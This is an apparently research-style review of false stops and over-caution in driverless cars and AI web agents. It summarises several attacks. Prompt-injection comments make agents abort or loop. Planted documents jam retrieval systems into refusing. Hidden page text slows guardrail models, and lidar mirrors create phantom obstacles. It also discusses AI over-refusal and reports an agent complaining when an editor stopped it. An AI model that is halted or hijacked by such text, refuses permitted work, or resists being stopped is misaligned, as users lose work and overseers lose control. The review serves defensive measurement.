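*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the closest successor, looks for bad routes instead of permanent stops. It started with six drives in which Apollo 7.0 took the best path. It then added or removed traffic cones and other vehicles in ways that should not have affected that path, and checked whether Apollo still took it. It compares two drives instead of checking the invariant. The search uses the car's path, so it doesn't depend on the planner's source code.

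With four hours of testing per drive, the method found an average of 63.9 scenes in which Apollo chose a worse path. When the researchers applied the same comparison to the output of seven existing tools built to find safety failures, the best tool found 17.2. None of the seven found any in the plain lane-following drive, because they didn't vary fixed obstacles. Testing for collisions therefore finds some over-caution by accident but misses much of it.

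Cheng and colleagues also had people review the scenes and counted a path as worse only if every reviewer agreed, which left 38.7 of the 63.9 cases. The reviewers confirmed all nine cases from lane following but only 1.1 of 5.8 from the drive that involved leaving a road. Over-caution is evidently easy to judge on a straight lane and hard in more complicated manoeuvres, which supports Wan and colleagues' decision to write invariants only for clear cases.

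The cause in 29% of the scenes was that Apollo exaggerated the effect of an obstacle at the edge of the lane. In another 28% it misjudged the space between obstacles, in 12% it was too cautious about nearby vehicles, and in 10% it focused too much on keeping away from fixed obstacles. In one case a 2.1-metre-wide car treated a 3.5-metre lane as impassable. The 0.4-metre buffers from version 5.0 can't easily explain this, because they would have left about 2.7 metres if the obstacles stayed at the edge. Something else in version 7.0 was also too cautious.

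The two groups differ on how much room a car must have before its caution counts as excessive. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the car can pass more than half a metre from every obstacle. The narrow lane in the PlanFuzz study leaves 30 centimetres, which would not meet that standard. Cheng and colleagues also discard any drive that the car fails to complete, reasoning that other tools can catch those with a time limit. Their method therefore measures detours but reveals little about permanent stops, and they did not run PlanFuzz alongside it.

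Sometimes the perception software, not the planner, causes the excessive caution. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed everyday roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees in simulated streets, following official placement guidelines. Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. The simulated camera and lidar data were normal, but Apollo's perception software misread them. For example, it mistook bins for pedestrians, so Apollo waited for them to move. In some scenes the software became overloaded and detected a red light that wasn't there, and in at least one it mistook a red light for green.

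If the car mistakes a bin for a pedestrian, a planner that waits is working correctly. PlanFuzz and the method of Cheng and colleagues would miss this error because they give the planner a perfect description of the scene. To find false stops, a developer has to test both the planner alone and the whole system. The first test shows which part to repair, and the second catches errors that start before the planner.

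### Planners that learn from data

All of these flaws were in planners that follow written rules. Wan and colleagues chose such planners because in 2022 they considered planners that learn from examples of driving still experimental. A learned planner has no line of code that sets a buffer of 0.4 metres, so it can't have this error in the same form. But it may have learned equivalent behaviour from cautious examples, and nobody could find that by reading the code.

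The published tests don't show whether planners are too cautious, because they test for the opposite error, failing to stop. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in 82 scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. Flow Planner failed in 57% of them and Diffusion Planner in 28%, almost always by hitting the car in front. These results don't rule out false stops, because a planner that brakes too late for a car can still stop unnecessarily for a box beside the road. *SafePlanner* (2026), another recent method for testing planners, is also aimed at safety.

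Planning invariants should carry over to learned planners with little change, because they concern only the planner's inputs and outputs. The guidance would need replacing, because a learned planner has no comparisons written in its code to measure. Wan and colleagues suggest using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input shift its output. Random sampling within the invariants needs neither comparisons nor gradients, and it would be an easy first experiment.

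### Stops for objects that do not exist

A car can also stop because someone has caused its sensors to give a false reading. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about $60 worth of ordinary mirrors to make a lidar report an obstacle where there was none. Lidar calculates distance from the time laser light takes to return, as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so a mirror can make a real surface appear somewhere else. As in semantic denial of service, the sensor works correctly and the driving software stops the car, but here the obstacle doesn't exist.

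The researchers tested this on a real Kia running Autoware in self-driving mode at 8 km/h. In every successful trial the car stopped for the phantom, which the detection software classified as a vehicle with at most 74% confidence. In simulation, the car was travelling at just over 25 km/h and braked to a halt in about a second. A following car then hit it from behind in all three reported set-ups. That outcome depends on how the following car drives, and the simulated one used only a basic rule for keeping its distance.

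Yahia and colleagues conclude that the planner behaved as designed and that the weakness lies at the sensor. Changing the safety buffer would not help, since any planner should stop for what looks like a car in its path. Defences have to establish whether the object is real. A thermal camera exposed the phantom by showing no difference between its position and the surrounding ground, but thermal cameras work less well in hot weather and on small or distant objects. The researchers also propose comparing lidar with ordinary cameras and radar. Their test car relied mainly on lidar to detect objects, so cars that already make this comparison might react differently.

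Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and other robots, and traced how sensor errors affect the vehicle's movement. A false obstacle generally causes hard braking only if it persists over many frames, survives comparison with the other sensors, and appears to be close to the car or about to get close. Developers can intervene at each of these conditions. Because an attack has to meet all of them, experiments that fool a detector on single images overstate the danger to a complete car.

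### How little attack research looks at planning

Wan and colleagues found no earlier research on attacks on planning, and the surveys suggest that few researchers study them even now. Zhang and colleagues compare their review with seven earlier ones, five of which don't cover such attacks. Their own review does, but it starts from the sensors and leaves out systems in which a single learned model does all the driving.

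For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for studies that followed an attack through to a failure of the vehicle. They kept 21 of the 9,748 papers they found, which shows how seldom researchers check whether fooling one component changes what the car does. The count doesn't measure research on planning, because they considered only attacks on learned components, which excludes the rule-based planners that PlanFuzz tested.

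## Measuring how easily page content stops a web agent

Researchers who attack web agents usually measure whether the agent still finishes its task, because software can check this. Most of them are studying theft or sabotage, though, and record unfinished tasks as a side effect. Fewer studies set out to stop the agent. Their attacks make it abandon its task, refuse because the content looks unsafe, repeat itself endlessly, or become too slow to be useful.

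### Abandoned tasks and loops

The main evidence on abandoned tasks and loops comes from Shapira and colleagues. They built a city-guide website with a comment section, posted hostile comments as text or images, and gave four agents ordinary jobs such as summarising the page. The agents were OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator.

Their headline success rate of 80% to 100% covers all nine kinds of attack, from switching on a camera to faking a summary, not just denial of service. Denial of service succeeded 90% to 100% of the time in a follow-up experiment on Browser Use alone. The researchers ran that agent with several language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and made 20 attempts for each pairing of attack and model. They don't say how many of the successes were aborted tasks and how many were loops. The rates are also imprecise because 20 attempts is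 a small sample, and 18 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

The evidence for the other three agents consists of individual demonstrations. The researchers describe eight in detail, of which only the looping crash of OpenOperator concerns availability, and none shows an aborted task. They also report getting Operator to loop when the user had told it to handle the whole job unsupervised. The claim that a comment could stop Browser Use on the models of early 2025 is therefore well supported. It is plausible that a comment could stop the other three agents too, but this is much less well supported.

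Stopping the agent was not much easier than misusing it. File theft and unauthorised posting worked in 80% to 100% of the same trials, which overlaps with the range for denial of service. The attacks differed more in the effort they took. The text for the simpler ones, including denial of service, tended to work unchanged across models, while the more complex ones sometimes needed rewording.

### Refusals triggered by alarming content

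An agent can also stop because its model, or a filter around the model, wrongly flags harmless material as dangerous. Researchers first studied this in retrieval systems, which find documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model to use in its answer. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to make the model refuse to answer.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, used the term "jamming" for adding a document that stops a system from answering a question. They added one document per question to collections of millions of documents, and counted a question as jammed only if the system had answered it before. On six small and medium-sized open models, the method jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model and the set-up. Each document affected only the question it was made for.

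The researchers found the wording by trial and error against the target system, which took about 5,000 queries per document, based on the averages they report. The result was gibberish that a simple check for unnatural text could detect. The documents also worked poorly on models other than the one they were made for, jamming at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plain written instruction to ignore the other documents needed no trial and error and jammed up to 90% of questions on some of the small models, but it works only on a model that follows instructions from untrusted sources.

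Shafran and colleagues also compared their results with published safety rankings. Llama 2 7B, which one prominent benchmark rated the most trustworthy of the models they compared, was the easiest to jam. This makes sense because reluctance to answer raises a model's score on such a benchmark. But the comparison covers only three models, and one of those was a variant of the model they had actually jammed. It shows that a good safety score doesn't protect against jamming, but not that it reliably makes a model easier to jam.

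In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) looked for short texts that make a safety filter reject safe requests, whereas most research on these filters looks for dangerous requests that get through. With full access to the open filter model Llama Guard 3, they found texts of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of safe requests. Llama Guard 3 was easier to exploit this way than the first Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers had not been testing for this kind of false alarm.

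Two things limit how far this result applies to web agents. First, the attacker has to get the text into the template that the user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a flaw in that software or persuading the user to download a bad template. That is much harder than posting a comment. Second, when the researchers could only query a model from outside, the success rate fell to at most 15.5% on GPT-4o. They attribute this to GPT-4o being a reasoning model, which is doubtful because GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage.

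#### Newer models

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) reduced the number of texts needed for blocking with MutedRAG, a method in which a single text that looks unsafe can make a retrieval system refuse many different questions. The method relied on older models refusing too readily. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, later tested the earlier methods on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives their results for one set of questions on an old small model and on GPT-5.2, with and without a filter that removes suspected injections. PoisonedRAG was designed to plant false answers.

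| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming (2024) | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG (2025) | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 45.6% | 42.8% | 28.7% |

The two methods built specifically to cause refusals work much less well on newer models. PoisonedRAG, which supplies plausible content instead of gibberish or commands, works almost as well as before. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that newer models are better at ignoring a stranger's instructions but still take account of what a document states. Their own documents describe the subject of the question as risky to discuss, without giving any instructions, and the model applies its own safety rules and declines. Because companies train their models to refuse for similar reasons, a document that works on one model often works on another that the attacker has never queried.

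After filtering, the method beat the average of the best earlier results by 67.3%. This gain is relative, so if the earlier average success rate were 30%, the new rate would be about 50%. A current model with a filter in front of it can evidently still be made to refuse a harmless question.

How far this carries over to web agents is less certain. An agent is an easier target in one respect, because it reads whatever page its task leads to, whereas a hostile document in a retrieval system has to outrank others before the model sees it. But an agent that meets an alarming page can go back and try another site, while a retrieval system gets only one attempt at an answer. None of these studies measured how often agents recover this way.

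### Delays

The last effect delays the agent without disabling it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the guardrail instead of the agent. Many guardrails are language models that write an analysis before allowing each action. The researchers found page text, invisible to human visitors, that makes this analysis extremely long.

They tested it on their own shopping site with ten tasks. The guardrail's average time per step rose from 1.28 seconds to 35.28 seconds, or 27.6 times as long. In the worst case, a checkout, the guardrail took almost 22 minutes over 15 steps. Yet the number of completed tasks fell only from five to four, or to three when the software blocked any action whose check ran past a time limit. With ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance. The slowdown is much clearer, but it depended heavily on the guardrail's model. The same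 text slowed a guardrail based on Qwen3.5-9B by a factor of less than three.

*OTora* (2026) shows the same pattern in agents without any attack on a guardrail. Its attack made whole tasks take more than ten times as long while the answers stayed correct. A tester who counts completed tasks without setting a deadline would miss the attack. An agent that takes 20 minutes to buy a ticket has failed if the tickets sell out first, so a test of availability needs a time limit that matches the task.

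### Utility under attack

The usual way to put a number on lost work comes from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. Their benchmark gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The tasks are things like paying a bill or booking a hotel. Each setting also has attacker's goals, such as sending money to a stranger, and the researchers hide text pursuing one of those goals in the data that the agent reads. Pairing tasks with goals gives 629 test cases. AgentDojo reports three figures:

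- *benign utility* is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
- *utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects, although hostile text is present;
- *targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out.

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks on clean pages and 50 of 100 when the pages contain hostile text. Its loss of availability is:

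80% − 50% = 30 percentage points

The agent has lost 30/80, or 37.5%, of the work it could otherwise do, even if it never carried out the attacker's goal. In that case, a report that gave only the attack success rate would show 0% and make the agent look perfectly safe.

Counting every failure under attack can also overstate the loss. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the share of cases in which the agent does not complete the task under attack, which they call the untargeted attack success rate. This rate would be 50% for the agent in the example, but that agent fails 20 of the 100 tasks even without an attack. Only a comparison with the clean run isolates the attack's effect, so *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares each model's score under attack with its own clean score, not with other models' scores.

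Debenedetti and colleagues say that utility under attack can be read as robustness to denial of service. Most of the ten models they tested in 2024 lost between 10 and 25 points of utility when attacked. However, none of the attacks was designed to stop the agent. The standard attack told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, so the lost work was a side effect. An attacker who wanted only to stop the agent would presumably reduce utility further, so 10 to 25 points is a low estimate for those models.

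#### Resisting the attacker and still losing the task

*INFUSE* (2026) shows how far the two measures can come apart. It tests agents on 40 tasks, with another language model judging the results.

| Model | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 22.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 77.5% | 62.6% | 14.9 points |

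Attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 a quarter as often as against GPT-4o mini, but they reduced its task completion more. Even if every successful attack had also made the agent fail the user's task, that would explain only 8.4 points of the 22.4-point drop. The other 14 points must come from runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. Choosing between the two models by attack success rate alone would therefore favor the one that is easier to stop.

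The measured loss depends on how the tasks are scored. *INFUSE* also scores them with executable tests, and by that measure GPT-4o mini fell from 37.5% to 31.7%, a loss of 5.8 points instead of 14.9. AgentDojo uses ordinary code instead of a language model to check the final state of the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues reasonably argue that text able to mislead the agent might also mislead a model acting as judge.

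#### Other reasons for a failed task

Sometimes an agent fails the user's task without a false stop, because it carries out the attacker's task and never returns to the user's. *Will the User Ever Know?* ran five attacks on AgentDojo. All five lowered utility, and the more successful attacks tended to lower it further. That loss comes from the agent obeying the attacker, and making the agent more cautious might well reduce it.

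*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's hostile text makes the task impossible by overwriting information the agent needs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents. Even an agent that ignored the attack couldn't complete that task, and it should stop and tell the user. These cases make agents look more fragile than they are. They are also unrealistic, at least as a model of the open web, because an attacker who posts a comment under an article can't delete the article.

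The three standard figures cannot separate the causes of failure, so to find the false stops, a tester has to sort the failed runs by cause: the agent did what the attacker wanted, the data were gone, the agent ran out of time, or it gave up although it could have continued. *INFUSE* provides part of this breakdown by reporting how often each model refuses.

Filters can also make agents less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, switching on an injection detector cut GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 32%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero, but it also cut the model's success on clean tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Even with no attacker, the filter reduced availability more than the attacks in AgentDojo did for most models.

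Guards don't have to raise that many false alarms. *WARD* (2026) tested guard models on 802 web tasks whose pages it assumed were harmless. An existing eight-billion-parameter guard raised an alarm on 11.6% of the agent's steps and lowered task completion by 9.8 points. The small guard that *WARD* proposes raised an alarm on 0.2% of steps and lowered completion by 0.4 points. The new guard's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the gap is large.

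#### Benchmarks with real web pages

AgentDojo's agents call software functions such as "read file" rather than clicking through pages. WASP, a later benchmark, is closer to a web agent's work. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), it places hostile text on pages of the discussion site Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, with 37 clean tasks and 84 attack cases. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP also distinguishes attacks that get part of the way from those that reach their goal. This scoring is useful for studying hijacking, but it would count a web agent that simply gives up as a success for the defence, because the agent makes no progress towards the attacker's goal.

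Reporting has improved since 2024. *RAISED* (2026) gives clean utility, utility under attack and attack success side by side, both for AgentDojo and for a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Other benchmarks still omit utility under attack. *Heads of Security* had to add it, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, to a benchmark that recorded only whether the attack succeeded. None of these benchmarks has a standard set of attacks meant to make the agent stop. Until one does, published utility losses will mostly measure how much attacks with other goals disrupt the user's task.

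### Cases outside the laboratory

The one well-documented case of page content halting a working agent is still the Wikipedia episode of March 2026. Less than a week after the test string silenced TomWikiAssist, the agent was answering questions on its talk page again. An editor pasted the string a second time, and it had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, an editor then read the agent's public code and found that its operator had changed it between the two attempts. The agent then complained that the editor had interfered with its ability to take part in the discussion. Wikipedia's administrators finally silenced it there through the ordinary measure of removing its right to edit even its own talk page.

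According to clawtom, the operator had to block the string and also clear the saved record of earlier sessions, which still contained it. Frichette explains that many applications send the whole conversation back to the model with each new request, so text the agent has read once can make every later request fail until someone deletes it.

Press coverage makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. Gizmodo reported on the kill switch, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* covered the ban, but both articles are about this one agent and quote its blog.

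People have also put this string in places other than the blog already mentioned. A file called *Development process*, which appears in the code search of the wiki software DokuWiki, includes it as part of an initiative called no-agents.md and tells agents not to engage with the project for any purpose. Frichette also lists a sighting in malware, where it was probably meant to hinder analysts who use Claude to reverse-engineer programs. These reports show that people placed the string, but not that any agent read it and stopped or that any user lost anything. Whether a site's owner is entitled to turn agents away like this is a separate legal question.

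Anthropic has disabled the string, so all of these attempts should now be harmless. There appears to be no well-documented public case of ordinary text persuading or alarming someone's agent into stopping in everyday use.

That is a thin record compared with the one for vehicles, which includes dozens of conings and police files. Part of the gap may exist because people stop agents less often. Coning a car makes a good video, and someone who can plant text on a page that agents read can probably earn more by stealing than by stopping them. But much of the gap could exist because stopped agents are hard to notice. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik warns that the record of such a stop can look like a normal completion unless the software treats it as an error. He is especially concerned about agents that audit or evaluate other systems, because one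 that stops early collects no evidence, and the lack of evidence could be mistaken for a clean result.

The evidence on web agents includes precise measurements of lost tasks but hardly any incidents, whereas the evidence on vehicles includes many incidents but hardly any measurements of lost service. To find out which laboratory results matter in practice, an operator could start by counting the tasks that end early without an error and reading the last page the agent saw before each one ended.

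## Choosing how cautious to be

Every false stop comes from a choice about how much doubt should be enough to stop the machine. Elementary decision theory offers a rule for making that choice. Let p be the chance that an apparent hazard is real, H the harm of going on if it is, and D the cost of stopping. Going on costs p × H on average, while stopping costs D whether or not the hazard was real. The machine should therefore stop when:

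p × H > D

In other words, it should stop whenever p is above D/H. Take some invented figures. A driverless car detects something ahead that might be a person. Going on would do $1,000,000 of harm if it is one, and a stop costs $50 in delay and staff time. The threshold is:

$50 / $1,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

If a stop costs $50 and an accident costs $1,000,000, a car that is 99.99% sure the road is clear should still stop. The threshold is 99.995%, where 20,000 stops cost $1,000,000 and prevent, on average, one accident that would have cost the same. The other 19,999 are false stops, but a developer who accepts these figures has no reason to regard them as a fault.

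### Why a little doubt is enough

An attacker can make this car stop while spending almost nothing, because the tampering only has to raise the estimated probability of a hazard slightly. Suppose the car still puts the probability that going on is safe at 99.9%. Then p is 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm of going on is $1,000, which is 20 times the cost of stopping.

Knowing that most such scenes are pranks does little to change whether the car should stop. If 999 of every 1,000 similar scenes in a company's own records had turned out to be harmless, the chance of a real hazard would be the same 1 in 1,000, and the car would still be right to stop at all of them. Under the rule, it should drive on only once pranks outnumber real hazards by about 20,000 to one.

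Some people can stop a car without exploiting its uncertainty. When a man held the bumper of an occupied Waymo in May 2026, the danger to him was real, and a better camera would only have confirmed it.

### What a developer can change

The rule has three quantities, and a developer can work on each of them. The table uses invented figures throughout.

| Case | H | D | Stop when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
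| Ordinary street | $1,000,000 | $50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Car creeps past at walking pace | $20,000 | $50 | 1 in 400 |
| Stop with quick recovery | $1,000,000 | $5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ambulance stuck behind the car | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 |

*Better information about p* usually means a second look, using another sensor, a slightly different position or a remote assistant. Suppose this check adds a delay that costs $5, always clears a harmless scene, and misses one real hazard in 100. If p was 1 in 1,000, a clear result reduces it to about 1 in 100,000, and the car can go. The expected cost is about $15 ($5 for the delay and $10 for the remaining risk) instead of $50. But if the check misses one real hazard in ten, p only falls to 1 in 10,000 and the car must still stop. The check also has to depend on something the attacker hasn't changed, so a second camera looking at the same prop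 adds little.

*A lower H* mostly means a lower speed. At half the speed, a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy and more time to detect a mistake. In the table, creeping past raises the threshold from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400, so an attacker has to create 50 times as much doubt to force a full stop. The PlanFuzz paper similarly suggests a safety buffer that shrinks as the car slows down.

Slowing down doesn't help with every hazard, though, because some water is too deep to drive through at any speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the company's cars could slow but not stop on faster roads when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable.

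*A lower D*, achieved through quicker recovery, lowers the threshold, so a car that follows the rule will stop more readily. But each stop does a tenth of the damage, so the company still benefits unless stops become more than ten times as common. An operator that invests in recovery should therefore track the minutes lost as well as the number of stops, because stops may become more frequent while the service improves.

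### Where the rule misleads

The calculation treats each stop as a separate event, but cars that run the same software tend to stop for the same things. Suppose 20 of them meet one confusing scene on one street. Counted separately, the stops cost 20 × $50, or $1,000. If each stuck car also costs each of the other 19 another $50, the total is $20,000, and the true D is $1,000 per car. The cars would also compete for the same few remote assistants. Web agents that read the same page have the same problem.

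D also varies widely from one place to another. Under the invented figures, a car with an ambulance stuck behind it should keep going unless the chance of a real hazard is above 1 in 10. A planner with one fixed value of D will get such cases wrong, and an attacker can choose to stop the car where they arise.

The obvious repair, having the car estimate D as it drives, can fail because the car may overestimate D. Waymo's cars had a similar feature, meant to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how it failed. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then drove past it, because their software determined that they were impeding it. In the terms of the rule,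 they had overestimated D. Nobody was hit, but police issued 12 citations. Waymo changed the software that November, yet most of the violations behind a new federal inquiry came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A company whose car crashes faces lawsuits, repairs and perhaps the loss of its permit. When its car blocks a street, some of the harm falls on bus passengers and other drivers instead. A company that minimises only its own losses will therefore set D too low, and its cars will stop more often than the public would want.

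Finally, nobody can measure p to within 1 in 20,000 for a scene the car has never encountered. The rule shows which way a change shifts the decision, but its output shouldn't be used as a planner setting.

### The case for stopping

People who favour stopping argue that a false stop can be corrected, while a fatal crash can't be undone. A false stop is noticed at once because the passenger complains and traffic backs up, and somebody can get the car moving again. A developer who starts with too much caution can also relax it as evidence comes in, rather than learning that the car needs more caution after it has hit people.

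Waymo's safety record is the best evidence on this side. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports, from the company's figures, that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. An outside analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%, though only 35% in San Francisco.

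Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions. A bigger problem for choosing a stopping threshold is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the cars with reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. A computer doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, whatever its stopping threshold. The record therefore shows that a cautious car can be very safe, but not how many of those crashes would return if the car were slightly less cautious.

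Microsoft has written a similar preference into a draft code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time. The reasoning about cars applies fairly well to agents, since a user can usually repeat a failed task but can't always undo a payment or a public post. The claim that false stops are visible applies less well, because a stopped agent is much easier to overlook than a stopped car.

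### The case that over-caution is itself a hazard

Others dispute that stopping is the safe default. A car that stops in a traffic lane obstructs other vehicles, and some in San Francisco have blocked firehouse driveways. Passengers can also be in more danger in a stopped car than in a moving one, as the attack in May 2026 showed.

A sudden stop also raises the risk of a collision from behind, and Waymo's own data offer some evidence of this. Its safety page sorts injury crashes by type and compares the number of each with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

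| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least among the crash types for which the page gives a reduction. They make up roughly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have, against about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Other drivers running into cars that brake unexpectedly could produce this pattern, but the table can't confirm that, because it counts crashes regardless of fault and doesn't separate a Waymo that was struck from one that struck another car. A car that rarely causes crashes will also be left mostly with those that other people cause, and many of those would happen to a car waiting normally at a red light. Even if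 hesitation causes some front-to-rear injury crashes, Waymo's cars had 88 of them, well below the 169 expected from human drivers.

The comparison misses other harms from stopping because it includes only crashes in which something touched a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo. It doesn't count collisions between other cars swerving around a stationary Waymo, or longer waits for an ambulance. Judging whether over-caution is dangerous requires data on those events.

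### Planners that freeze and pedestrians who notice

Roboticists knew that too much caution could stop a robot well before there were driverless taxis. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might walk over the next few seconds. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until these areas cover all the floor in front of the robot. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stays where it is, although a person would walk through.

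Trautman and Krause argued that more precise predictions would not remove the cause of this problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot could know each person's intended path exactly and still find no gap, because the gap appears only when people move aside for one another. Their planner therefore predicted the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together, with each making some room for the others. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the real pedestrians or better.

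A later experiment by the same group, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), tested this with a real robot in a university cafeteria. At about 0.8 people per square metre, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. This is encouraging for driverless cars in ordinary traffic but much less so under attack, because the method relies on people making room, and someone who wants the car to stay put won't do that.

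In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled a crosswalk as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but if neither gives way, both lose, and the pedestrian loses far more. Pedestrians often wait for human drivers because the driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. A driverless car removes that risk. If it always yields and everyone knows it, pedestrians can step out with impunity.

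Millard-Ball didn't think this was all bad, because it might give city streets back to people on foot. But the cars would be slow there, which might put people off using them or lead governments to restrict pedestrians. The stopping rule, p × H > D, takes the number of apparent hazards as fixed, whereas in his game-theory model a car's willingness to stop changes how often people make it stop.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extends the game by letting the two sides approach step by step and watch each other. If they can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes a small chance of allowing a collision, which no company could defend programming into a car. The paper's more useful conclusion is that cars need other ways to signal and to discourage others from pushing in.

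Driverless cars have since fared better than the simple model would suggest. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to Sataua, which it could hardly do if pedestrians stepped out at every opportunity. The cars have also learned to creep forward to take their turn. Most pedestrians presumably just want to cross the road, and holding up a taxi saves them a few seconds at best. Millard-Ball's argument better fits the minority who want to stop the car.

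### Cars that went on when they should have stopped

Waymo's cars also made the opposite error several times in 2026. On two days in April, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The passenger who told Johns about such a ride that month said the car had first tried to merge into other lanes. A highway patrol car then followed it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo".

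In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a mistake about p, and the second is a mistake in weighing one danger against another. The second is understandable on a freeway, where stopping or swerving can kill someone. The June update made the cars better at recognising the zones, ranked the zones higher among the hazards and reduced speed whenever a car detected that it might be in one.

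The earlier fix wasn't enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall papers list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Wilkins adds that Waymo had updated the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. If these are the three incidents listed for 9 November, one of the dates is wrong, and they would be a failure of the new update only if the later date is correct.

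That month a Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder to try to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. To resume them in California, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The recall covered all 4,488 cars and still had no fix at the end of November.

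A second recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane events. Its 82% figure is not evidence for or against the ban, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

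These events are evidence against trying to fix coning by making the cars less cautious around cones. Within a few years, one company's cars have waited for cones that weren't blocking their road and have also driven between cones that closed it. No single level of caution can correct both errors, because raising it would keep more cars out of closed lanes but cause more false stops, and lowering it would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better recognition.

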